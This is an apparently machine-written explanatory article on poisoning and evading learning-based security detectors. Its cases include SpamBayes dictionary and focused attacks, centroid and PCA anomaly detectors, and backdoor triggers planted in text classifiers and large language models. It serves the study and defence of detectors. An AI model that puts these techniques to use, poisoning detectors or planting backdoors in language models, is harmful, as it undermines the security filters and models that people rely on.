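# Poisoning and probing of learning-based security detectors, and how deploying a detector can make attacks easier

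## What is a learning-based detector, and why can attackers write some of its training data?

A learning-based detector is a program that sorts emails, files or network traffic into harmful and harmless using rules that a computer has fitted to examples. Older filters and scanners used rules that people wrote, such as lists of suspicious words or the fingerprints of known viruses, and many products still use both kinds of rules. Spam filters, malware scanners and intrusion detectors (programs that watch a computer or network for signs of a break-in) use learning because attackers change their methods faster than people can write rules.

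Learning from examples creates a weakness because attackers supply some of them. Poisoning means changing a detector's training data so that the detector later makes the decisions the attacker wants. Probing means sending items to a detector and using its answers to learn how it decides. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first poisoning attacks to computer security, with one in 2006 on a system that generated signatures for computer worms and one in 2008 on a spam filter.

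### From an email to a verdict

The filter in the 2008 attack was SpamBayes, a free program with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. It is simple enough to follow all the way through, and Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out its steps. The filter first cuts a message into tokens, roughly its words. The tokens are the message's features, meaning the measurable properties on which the decision rests. For each token *w* the filter computes a spam score from the mail it has trained on:

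score(*w*) = *s*(*w*) / (*s*(*w*) + *h*(*w*))

Here *s*(*w*) is the share of training spam that contains the token, and *h*(*w*) is the share of legitimate mail, or ham, that contains it. A token that occurs in 4% of the spam and 1% of the ham scores 0.8. The filter pulls the scores of rare tokens toward a preset value, because a few messages are weak evidence. It then combines the scores of the most significant tokens into one number between 0 and 1 for the whole message.

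A threshold turns the score into a verdict. SpamBayes has two thresholds. By default, it labels a message ham if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between. The action taken after the verdict is a separate choice. Microsoft 365, for example, rates spam 5 or 6 and high-confidence spam 7 to 9, and administrators choose whether to send such mail to the junk folder, quarantine it or delete it.

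Detectors process files in much the same way. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which software reads a file without running it and converts it into a list of numbers *x*. The detector computes a score *f*(*x*) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the file is malware, and flags the file if *f*(*x*) exceeds a threshold τ. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of data on 3.2 million files, uses 2,568 numbers to describe a Windows program, including its header fields, text strings and signing certificates.

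If the owner later retrains the filter on the mail that has arrived, the email and its label become part of the training data, and its words change the score of every future message that contains them.

### Two errors and one threshold

A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it passes. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below is a worked example from *FP%/FN% Percentages*, a help page for SpamAssassin, another free spam filter. The figures in the other rows are invented to show the direction in which each error rate changes.

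| Score needed to flag a message | False positives (of 1,500 good messages) | False negatives (of 1,000 spam messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 (2.0%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| Middle | 2 (0.13%) | 30 (3.0%) |
| High | 0 (0%) | 120 (12%) |

Most people would rather delete some spam by hand than lose an email from their bank, so the notes to jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* advise a threshold at which false positives are much rarer than missed spam. SpamAssassin's own test results, *stats-set1*, show a similar imbalance at one fixed threshold, with 2.75% of good mail flagged and 13.9% of spam missed. A sensibly tuned filter therefore lets some spam through even before a spammer attacks it.

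The trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms gets worse as the number of events grows. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's systems, which produced about 415,000 log events a day. Hand-written attack patterns caught 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to 100 false positives a day, they caught 1%. Simulated figures don't transfer directly to a real network, but wherever attacks are rare and events are many, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than analysts can handle.

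### Why detectors need retraining

Most learning methods assume that the items a detector will meet resemble the ones it trained on. Security data constantly violate that assumption because harmful and harmless items change over time. This change is called concept drift, and it forces retraining. Part of it is deliberate: *Trident* (2026) describes a cycle in which defenders update their systems and attackers modify their programs in response. Malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools. Joyce and colleagues collected files for 64 weeks and set aside the last 12 weeks for testing. In those 12 weeks, 75 malware families that were absent from the year before appeared at least ten times each.

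Changes in harmless software can hurt a detector just as badly. Canale trained a neural network on the raw bytes of Windows programs. It caught 99.9% of malware while flagging 0.1% of harmless files, as long as the harmless files came from build tools represented in its training data. Canale then withheld from training every harmless program built with one common Microsoft toolset. The network gave 18% of these files a malware score above 0.999, and at any threshold strict enough to keep false positives to 1%, it caught no malware. A second model, which used structural features of the file, still caught 99.2%. The network had learned to recognize traces of the build tools, which happened to separate malware from harmless files in its training set. A learning-based detector picks up whatever distinguishes the two classes in its training examples, so someone who can choose some of those examples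 may be able to influence what it learns.

Leaving a detector unchanged is a poor option. When Microsoft stopped producing new spam definitions for its SmartScreen filters in November 2016, it left the old ones in place and warned, in *Exchange spam confidence level (SCL) thresholds*, that their effectiveness would probably degrade. Owners can retrain a detector on a fixed schedule or only when a monitor detects drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares both approaches with a detector that never changes. Retraining in response to drift is harder than it sounds because the most common monitors track the detector's error rate. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that this requires the true labels immediately, but in malware work they usually arrive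 late.

### Where the examples and labels come from

Each round of retraining needs fresh examples, and somebody or something must label them.

Users do much of the labelling for email. According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, the company receives a copy of every message that a user reports and may analyse it, and Gmail gets more efficient at identifying similar messages as users report more spam. Microsoft's filter also uses feedback from users of Outlook.com, its consumer mail service, and the company invites them to report both missed spam and legitimate mail marked as spam. Neither company discloses how much weight a single report carries.

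Analysts give better labels, but more slowly. Microsoft's *Spam confidence level (SCL) in EOP* lists grading by a human analyst among the sources of a message's spam score. Expert inspection of malware is slow enough that researchers put a lot of work into avoiding it. Minnei and colleagues had analysts label only the most informative new files, often those near the threshold, and let the detector label the ones it was most confident about. This cut manual labelling by up to 90% with about the same accuracy as labelling everything. It also meant that the detector was trained on some of its own verdicts. This is an example of a feedback loop, in which a detector's decisions, or users' reactions to them, become its later training data.

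Malware researchers also take labels from other scanners. Joyce and colleagues used files from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can submit a file for about 70 antivirus products to examine. They labelled a file malicious if at least five products without known ties to one another flagged it, and harmless if none did on a fresh scan at least 30 days after submission. Without the wait, they would have labelled 6,315 files harmless that no product flagged at first but that later met the standard for malicious. Large security companies add files from their customers' machines and exchange samples with one another.

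Some intrusion detectors learn without labels. They record a network's traffic for a week or so, treat it as normal, and raise an alarm when later traffic deviates from it. Anyone who can send packets across the network during that time can therefore influence what the detector treats as normal.

### The contamination assumption

Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, coined the term "contamination assumption" for the assumption that an attacker can control some of the victim's training data. Spammers can do this to a spam filter because it has to learn from the spam they write.

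Careful labelling does not stop attackers from poisoning the training data. If an organisation retrains on all its mail, the attacker's messages are included automatically. If employees label a training set by hand, they will correctly label the attacker's messages as spam and include them. If the organisation retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write anything in the body of a message but could not choose its header, and that every attack message would be labelled spam. Under those limits, an attacker with 1% of the training messages could still make SpamBayes useless.

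How much control is too much? The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker supplies or alters. A theorem that Kearns and Li published in 1993 gives a worst-case answer. Suppose the owner wants a detector that errs on at most a fraction ε of items. An attacker with complete control over a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent this if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

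For an error rate of 1%, that means just under 1% of the data. The bound assumes an attacker who can freely choose both content and labels, and few real attackers can. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that outsiders can usually create only harmful examples. Tricking someone into marking good mail as spam is also easier than the reverse. In a small office, then, a poisoner can more plausibly get good mail blocked than get spam accepted. On a public webmail service, however, spammers can open accounts and mislabel messages on purpose. A traffic monitor that trains without labels has no such protection in either direction.

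### A map of the attacks

In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classified attacks on detectors along three axes, and later work still builds on their scheme.

*Influence* describes what the attacker can manipulate. A causative attack changes the training data, which most authors now call poisoning. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur can't distinguish the two, so training it on the second as good mail makes it more likely to accept the first. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and changes the inputs. For example, the spammer replaces telltale words in the advertisement with rarer synonyms.

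*Security violation* describes which kind of error the attacker wants the detector to make. An integrity attack aims for false negatives, such as a spam advertisement that reaches the inbox. An availability attack aims to cause enough false positives, or sufficiently damaging ones, that the detector does harm or its owner switches it off. For example, a spammer might fill junk mail with everyday words until the filter starts to block ordinary correspondence.

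An attack's *specificity* ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. In a targeted attack, a company bidding for a contract may want only a rival's offer to go to the customer's junk folder. In an indiscriminate attack, a bulk spammer may be satisfied if any one of a thousand variants of a message gets through.

The axes are independent, so there are eight combinations, but attackers do not use them equally. Huang and colleagues reported in 2011 that the known attacks on deployed spam filters were mostly exploratory integrity attacks, in which spammers disguised their messages. They also added privacy violations, in which the attacker infers confidential information from a detector's responses, and widened availability to cover attacks that cause many false positives and false negatives. NIST still uses integrity, availability and privacy as its main headings.

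### Disguise, poisoning and what the attacker knows

Evasion means getting a harmful item past a detector, either by disguising the item or by poisoning the detector's training data so that the unaltered item may get through. (NIST uses "evasion" only for disguise.) A disguised message helps only its sender, and may sell less well because it is garbled. A poisoned filter also misjudges mail from people who had no part in the attack, until someone cleans the data and retrains it. However, the attacker must wait for the owner to retrain the filter on the planted messages before starting the real campaign. A backdoor combines the two approaches. The attacker poisons the training data so that the detector learns to pass any item carrying a chosen mark, called the trigger, and later adds that mark to the harmful item.

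All of these attacks are easier when the attacker knows more about the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and internal design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the detector works and can at most submit items and see its answers. NIST calls the wide range of cases in between gray-box. White-box attackers are rare in practice, and researchers study them mainly to test defences against the worst case.

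Huang and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into the learning algorithm, the features and the data, and advise designers to assume that the algorithm is public. Their reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. The data are easier to protect, but a poisoner may not need them. Anyone could download the source code of SpamBayes, and for the crudest attack that Nelson and colleagues tried, the attacker had to know nothing about the victim except the language of their mail.

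## How can a few bad messages spoil a spam filter?

SpamBayes learns by counting words, so the effect of an extra message can be worked out with arithmetic alone, which makes it easier to follow than most later detectors.

### From word counts to a verdict

The filter's raw score for a token *w*, written P(*w*) here, is the share of spam that contains the token, divided by the sum of that share and the share of ham that contains it. A token that occurs only in ham scores 0, and one that occurs only in spam scores 1. Repeating a token within a message doesn't change its score.

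SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rare tokens toward a preset value *x*, a step called smoothing:

f(*w*) = (*s*·*x* + N(*w*)·P(*w*)) / (*s* + N(*w*))

Here N(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the token, and *s* is the weight of the preset value, measured in messages. The examples below use *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. With those settings, a word that appears in one spam message and no ham scores 0.75 instead of 1, and a word that appears in no training messages scores 0.5.

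SpamBayes judges a new message by the tokens whose scores lie farthest from 0.5, using at most 150 and ignoring any with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It runs two statistical tests on these tokens. The first gives a number near 1 when the token scores are mostly high, and the second does so when they are mostly low. The message score is the average of the first number and one minus the second. Consistent evidence pushes the message score close to 0 (ham) or 1 (spam). Strong evidence in both directions makes both tests give numbers near 0, so the message score ends up near 0.5 and the verdict is "unsure". Nelson and colleagues count an unsure verdict on good mail as nearly as bad as a false positive, because the user has to check those messages by hand.

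### What a hundred attack messages do to the scores

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. An attacker sends 100 more, the owner correctly labels them all as spam, and the filter retrains. The table shows what happens to three words that occur in every attack message.

| Word | Ham with the word | Spam with the word | Raw score | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
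| Common | 500 | 50 → 150 | 0.09 → 0.23 | 0.09 → 0.23 |
| Rare | 10 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 0.91 | 0.05 → 0.90 |
| New to the filter | 0 | 0 → 100 | none → 1 | 0.50 → 0.995 |

The rare word now occurs in 1.96% of the spam and 0.2% of the ham, so its new raw score is 1.96 / (1.96 + 0.2), or about 0.91. The common word still indicates ham because it appears in 500 good messages. The rare word appears in only ten good messages, and there are ten times as many attack messages.

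A word's raw score passes 0.5 when the word occurs in a larger share of the spam than of the ham. The attack puts each of its words into at least 100 of 5,100 spam messages, or just under 2%. Any of these words that occurs in a smaller share of the ham therefore becomes evidence of spam. These include many of the words that distinguish one person's mail, such as the names of clients and colleagues or the jargon of a trade. Smoothing doesn't prevent this, because it discounts words with few examples and the attack supplies at least 100 examples of each word.

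The effect on a whole message depends on its mix of words. If a good email has ten significant tokens, five like the common word and five like the rare one, the attack raises its message score from almost 0 to about 0.78, which SpamBayes labels unsure. With three common words and seven rare ones, the score rises to about 0.97, and the email goes to the spam folder.

### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues use two properties of the scoring rule to work out which words an attacker should include. Adding a word to the attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Extra words therefore never make the attack less effective. If the attacker knows nothing about the victim's mail, the best attack message contains every word that could appear in that mail.

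An attacker can't write a message containing every possible word, but can approximate one with a dictionary. In one version of the attack, Nelson and colleagues filled each message with an English dictionary of 98,568 words. In another, they used the 90,000 most frequent words from posts on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. This list added slang and common misspellings, and shared about 61,000 words with the dictionary. The researchers also simulated the ideal attack with every possible word.

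The test mail came from a research collection of 92,189 emails, built around the internal mail of the energy company Enron. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, then added attack messages and measured how the filter classified good mail from outside the training set. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of the good mail. The dictionary version did less damage. Under the ideal attack, the filter soon labelled all good mail as spam. Nelson and colleagues judged that at 1% most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter, though switching it off would let through all the spam it had been catching.

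In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, a doctoral thesis from the same project, Barreno (2008) varied the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 messages and the share of spam from 50% to 90%, and found that neither affected the result much.

The 1% figure counts messages, and as Nelson and colleagues point out, the attack messages are very long. At 204 attack messages, or 2%, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the clean mail, and the dictionary version contained seven times as many. Measured in tokens, the attacker had written more than 85% of the training data. SpamBayes records only whether a word occurs in a message, so one message with 90,000 different words changes 90,000 scores. A filter that learned from only a few hundred words of each message would force the attacker to send far more messages. The experiment therefore shows only that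 1% of the messages can be enough when the filter sets no such limit.

### Blocking one expected email

An attacker who wants to stop one particular email can send spam containing the words that email is likely to contain. For example, a company that wants a rival's bid to land in a customer's junk folder can send the customer spam that names the rival, its products and its employees. Once the filter has trained on that spam, it gives those words high spam scores, and most other mail is unaffected. Nelson and colleagues call this the focused attack. It uses the same principle as the dictionary attack, but the attacker knows more about the target email and can write much shorter messages.

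To test a targeted attack, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 good emails at random as targets and trained the filter on an unpoisoned inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They then simulated an attacker who guesses each word of the target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the filter's verdict changed on 60% of the targets. (Nelson and colleagues describe 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and a 50% chance of guessing each word, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

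Partial knowledge is enough because the words the attacker guesses correctly rise steeply in score, while the words the attacker misses fall slightly. The missed words fall because the total amount of spam has grown but the number of spam messages containing them has not. In the example above, a common word that the attack left out would fall only from 0.091 to 0.089.

The two experiments show that the attack works, but they do not establish how many messages it takes. When Barreno repeated the experiment with an attacker who knew half of the target's words, 100 attack messages against 5,000 clean ones were enough to make the filter misclassify nearly 100% of the targets, compared with 32% in the earlier paper. With 300 attack messages, the filter's verdict changed on every target, and 75% of them went to spam. Both experiments used 20 target emails.

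A focused attack is also harder to notice, because the filter keeps working normally on all other messages. RONI, a defence that Nelson and colleagues designed to reject training messages that measurably harm the filter, caught every dictionary attack message in a small test but could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam.

Both attacks rely on mail that the owner correctly labels as spam. An attacker who could get messages labelled as ham could lower spam scores instead of raising them. In *Misleading learners*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2009) added a third attack on SpamBayes, one that gets spam into the inbox.

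Other filters share the weakness to different degrees. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a later book chapter on the SpamBayes attacks, reports that BogoFilter, the learning component of SpamAssassin and the filter in the Thunderbird email program all use the same algorithm as SpamBayes. They differ mainly in how they split a message into tokens. SpamAssassin combines the learned score with many other checks, so Barreno expected the attacks to have little overall effect on it.

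### Poisoning as two nested problems

Researchers now describe poisoning in a general form that covers both attacks and applies to almost any learning-based detector. It consists of two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

Defender (inner problem): θ*(D_p) = the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ D_p)

Attacker (outer problem): choose D_p from Φ to maximise A(θ*(D_p); T)

D is the clean training data and D_p is the poison. θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights of a neural network, and L is the training loss, which measures how badly the detector fits its examples. The defender minimises L over all the data without knowing that some of it is poison. Φ describes what the attacker can do, for instance "at most 100 messages, all labelled spam". T is the set of items the attacker cares about, and A measures how well the trained detector serves the attacker on those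 items. A is often the detector's loss on T.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses one formula of this kind for both indiscriminate and targeted attacks. T is a representative sample of ordinary data for an indiscriminate attack and a few chosen items for a targeted one. The dictionary attack and the focused attack differ in the same way. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies the scheme to logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. The attacker must fix the poison's labels in advance and can choose only its features, like a spammer whose messages will always be labeled spam. The attacker succeeds by raising the detector's loss on the clean data alone, while the defender trains on both the clean data and the poison.

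Early work on this problem studied support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) credit Biggio and colleagues with one of the founding formulations, an attack that crafts training points to raise the model's error on test data.

SpamBayes is unusually easy to poison because its training consists of counting, so the attacker can tell from the scoring rule which words to include, without any search. In most other detectors, a single training example can shift every weight at once, and the poison's effect depends on a training run that hasn't happened yet. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that finding the best poison therefore takes a lot of computation, and that attackers have turned to approximate methods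 instead. This difficulty gives defenders only limited protection, because an attacker doesn't need the best possible poison.

The limits in Φ can be much tighter than they were for SpamBayes. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) studies an attacker who can only delete or duplicate real examples. In data from a trial of small loans to 16,560 Mexican businesses, 20 such changes turned a slightly negative estimate of the loans' effect on profit into a clearly positive one. The attacker knew the statistical model and all of the data, which few spammers do. But the example shows that poisoned data need not look strange, since every record in it was genuine.

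### The same weakness in newer text classifiers

Many modern text classifiers start from a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Their owners then train it further on labelled examples. The evidence mostly suggests that these models are no harder to mislead with a single word than filters that keep a table of word scores.

Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, tested whether rare words are easier to poison. They inserted a short phrase into 5% of a set of movie reviews and labelled those reviews negative. They tried four adjectives in the phrase, the most common occurring 1,681 times in the data and the rarest 18 times. An older type of classifier, which combined document-level features with logistic regression, mislabelled positive reviews containing the phrase as negative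 in 33% of cases with the most common adjective and 100% with the rarest. This matches the pattern in SpamBayes. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases with all four adjectives against BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used neural language models, which learned the false association even when the clean data contained many counterexamples.

A trigger can be a whole sentence instead of a single word. In *BhashaGuard*, Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026) poisoned classifiers for Hindi text. A rare word triggered the attack in up to 68.40% of cases, and a natural-sounding sentence did so in up to 98.94%. Accuracy on clean text stayed high, so an owner who checked only the usual test scores would see little wrong.

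In both studies the attacker could also change labels, which the attacks on SpamBayes did not require. Wrong labels can do damage even without a trigger. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites work in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly reduced a filter's accuracy. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that RoBERTa also lost accuracy on movie reviews, and lost more when the attacker could change more labels.

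*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied conditions closer to those of the SpamBayes attacks. It found that an attacker who could alter only harmful examples, amounting to 1% of the training data, could make a language-model classifier flag up to 100% of chosen kinds of harmless query.

A larger training set may not dilute the poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples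 also mattered more than their share when the team gave finished models further training. These models generate text rather than filter spam, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to spam filters.

Under SpamBayes's scoring formula, a larger training set should help protect the words it already contains. Suppose the inbox in the earlier example grows tenfold, and the rare word now appears in 100 of 50,000 ham messages. The same 100 attack messages then raise its score only to 0.50, instead of 0.91. But a word that occurs in no clean message still goes to 0.995, however large the inbox is, and an attacker who is free to choose the trigger can pick such a word.

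## How can an anomaly detector be trained to accept an attack as normal?

Anomaly detectors are intrusion detectors that learn from normal activity alone, without labels. They can catch previously unseen attacks, but they have to keep learning because normal activity changes over time (concept drift), and they treat whatever they accept as a new example of normal activity. An attacker can therefore send something slightly unusual, wait for the detector to adjust, and repeat this with slightly more unusual activity until the real attack passes as normal.

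### A centre and a radius

The simplest anomaly detector turns each item, such as a request to a web server, into a list of numbers and treats the list as a point in space. It averages its training points to find a centre *c*, and flags a new item *x* if it lies farther from the centre than a fixed radius *r*:

‖*x* − *c*‖ > *r*

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how much effort it takes to poison such a detector. The detector updates its centre after every item it accepts, but not after those it flags. The attacker knows the algorithm and the current centre, and can add new items but can't change old ones. An attacker could plausibly know the centre, since anyone who can watch the same traffic can compute nearly the same average. The radius never changes. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain that operators usually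 set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and that updating it automatically would give attackers something else to poison.

Suppose the attack lies at a distance *R* from the centre. The detector will accept it once the centre has moved a distance *D* = *R* − *r* towards it, where *r* is the detector's radius. Poison outside the radius is wasted because the detector flags it. The best poison therefore lies on the edge, on the straight line from the centre to the attack.

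If the detector starts with *n* points and never discards any, the first attack point moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + 1). The attacker places the next point on the edge of the shifted circle, which moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. Each point counts for less than the one before because the average includes more and more data. After *i* attack points the centre has moved

*D* = *r* · (1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)) ≈ *r* · ln(1 + *i*/*n*),

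so the attacker needs about

*i* ≈ *n*(e^(*D*/*r*) − 1) points.

Nelson and Joseph had already found this exponential cost in 2006, and it looked like good news for defenders. But a detector that never forgets also adapts more and more slowly to honest changes in traffic. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied a detector with a fixed window of *n* points. In the simplest version, each new point replaces an average one, so every attack point moves the centre by the same amount, *r*/*n*, and the cost is only

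*i* = *nD*/*r* points.

A detector that discards old data is easier to poison. For *n* = 100 and *D* = 3*r*, the attacker needs about 1,900 points if the detector keeps all its data, and 300 if it uses a fixed window.

Which point the detector discards makes little difference. If it deletes a random point, the attack takes the same effort on average. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, the centre still moved at a steady rate when the detector deleted the point nearest to the new one, although that rule seems safer because it preserves the variety of the old data. The centre moved faster when each item had more features.

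### When the attacker controls only part of the traffic

These costs assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Usually harmless traffic keeps arriving too, and it pulls the centre back. Let ν be the poisoning rate. Each attack point pushes the centre forward by *r*/*n*, while each harmless point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average, where *D* is the distance it has already moved. The two effects balance when ν*r* = (1 − ν)*D*, which gives

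*D* = *r* · ν/(1 − ν).

On average, the centre never moves farther than this, however long the attacker continues. An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move it by about 0.05 radii. The table compares the three situations for *n* = 100.

| Distance to move the centre | Attack points, all data kept | Attack points, fixed window | Poisoning rate needed, fixed window and mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
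| 0.18*r* | 20 | 18 | 15% |
| 1*r* | 172 | 100 | 50% |
| 3*r* | 1,909 | 300 | 75% |

The top row is the realistic one, because real exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) lie close to the boundary. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds against a detector trained on real web requests from a Fraunhofer research institute, and the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside it. At these distances, keeping all the data hardly helps the defender, and the attacker needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For one exploit, the formula predicted a minimum of 15.2%, and in simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

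Kloft and Laskov argue that generating this much traffic would be impractical at a busy site. On a small office server, however, a few hundred extra requests might be enough.

The limit on how far an attacker can move the centre also depends on the detector continuing to learn from harmless traffic. As the centre moves, some harmless items fall outside the radius and the detector discards them, which weakens the pull back towards the old centre. Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false positive rate and, if it exceeds a set maximum, stopping training and restoring an earlier state. With a maximum of 0.5%, the limit barely changes, rising for example from 0.176 to 0.182 radii at a poisoning rate of 15%. The owner needs a reliable estimate of the false positive rate, which Kloft and Laskov suggest getting by holding back new data, for a day if necessary, before training on it.

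### Rotating the normal subspace

A detector defined by a centre and a radius treats all directions alike, but real traffic varies much more in some directions than in others. In 2004, Lakhina and colleagues introduced another kind of detector, which uses this difference to look for floods of traffic crossing a large network. Researchers at Berkeley and Intel poisoned it using data from Abilene, the backbone of a US research network. They published their first results in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) and a fuller study in *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009).

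Every five minutes, the detector records the volume of traffic on 54 links, which gives a point with 54 coordinates. The volumes tend to rise and fall together over the day and the week, so most of the variation lies along a few directions. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds them. It picks the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation. Together they form the normal subspace. The detector splits each measurement *y* into a part inside this subspace and a part outside it,

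*y* = *y*ₙ + *y*ₐ,

and raises an alarm if ‖*y*ₐ‖², the squared length of the part outside, exceeds a threshold.

A flood that enters the network at one point and leaves at another adds traffic to every link on its route, so it shifts the measurement in a fixed direction that normally lies mostly outside the subspace. To hide the flood, the attacker sends irregular bursts of junk traffic, or chaff, along the same route throughout the training week. PCA selects directions by variance alone, so enough variance along the route rotates the subspace towards it. The later flood then falls mostly inside the subspace and leaves little outside to trigger an alarm.

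This takes less traffic than one might expect, because variance grows with the square of the burst size. Bursts of size θ in a fraction *p* of the time slots add *p*θ to the average traffic and *p*(1 − *p*)θ² to the variance. Sending bursts twice as large in 10% of the slots instead of 20% adds the same average traffic but more than twice the variance.

Rubinstein and colleagues trained the detector on one poisoned week and simulated a flood on each of the network's 144 routes in each five-minute slot of the next. They compared three attackers:

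- One knew nothing about the traffic and added chaff at random.
- One could see the traffic on the link where the chaff entered, and added more when that link was already busy.
- One knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and could add chaff anywhere. The researchers considered this unrealistic and included it to find the limits of the attack.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of the floods. In the 2008 experiments, the attacker who could see one link doubled that rate by adding 4% to the traffic on the poisoned links. When the attacker added 10%, Rubinstein and colleagues measured a miss rate of 24%. (Rubinstein's doctoral thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, puts the increase at sevenfold instead of sixfold.) With the same 10%, the all-knowing attacker got 38% of floods through, and more than 90% with about 30% extra traffic. That much extra traffic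 might itself attract attention, so the one-link attacker is probably the better guide to the risk. When that attacker added 10%, the detector still caught about three-quarters of the floods.

The team chose the two test weeks because the detector missed the fewest floods in them. This makes the clean detector look good, but it also rules out an unusually difficult week as the cause of the poor results after poisoning. Using more than four principal components did not help against the attack.

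### The boiling frog

Spreading the poisoning over several weeks makes it harder to notice. Rubinstein and colleagues called this the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale of a frog that stays in slowly heating water. The detector retrains every week, leaving out any measurements it flagged. The attacker begins with a little chaff, most of which gets into the next week's training data. The retrained detector tolerates slightly more, so the attacker adds slightly more. Removing flagged data gives little protection because the detector that flags it was trained on the earlier chaff.

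If the added chaff increased traffic by 5% each week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of getting the flood through. The compounded increase is about 16%, which many network operators might attribute to ordinary growth.

The evidence for gradual poisoning is weaker than the evidence for the one-week attack. In the 2009 study, Rubinstein and colleagues tested gradual poisoning on synthetic traffic that followed the same pattern every week, because the real Abilene traffic changed too much over six months for the PCA detector to work consistently even without an attacker. They argue that the detector's failure still matters because steady traffic should be the easy case for PCA. But on a network whose traffic changes as much as Abilene's, poisoning may not be the detector's main problem.

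### A defence built on medians

The team's defence, also called ANTIDOTE, keeps the idea of a normal subspace but changes how the detector finds it. Ordinary PCA measures spread by the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can dominate. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation:

MAD = 1.486 · median(|*r*ᵢ − median(*r*)|)

The factor 1.486 makes the median absolute deviation (MAD) agree with the standard deviation for normally distributed data. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the MAD is 1.5. If an attacker changes the 5 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 43.6 and the MAD stays at 1.5. Large bursts of chaff therefore have much less influence on which directions the detector treats as normal.

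There is no exact formula for the directions with the greatest MAD, so ANTIDOTE searches for them over a grid of candidate angles, using a method by Croux and colleagues. It also replaces the original alarm threshold, which assumed that the traffic left outside the subspace followed a bell curve. Large values were more common than in a bell curve, so ANTIDOTE uses medians to fit a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values.

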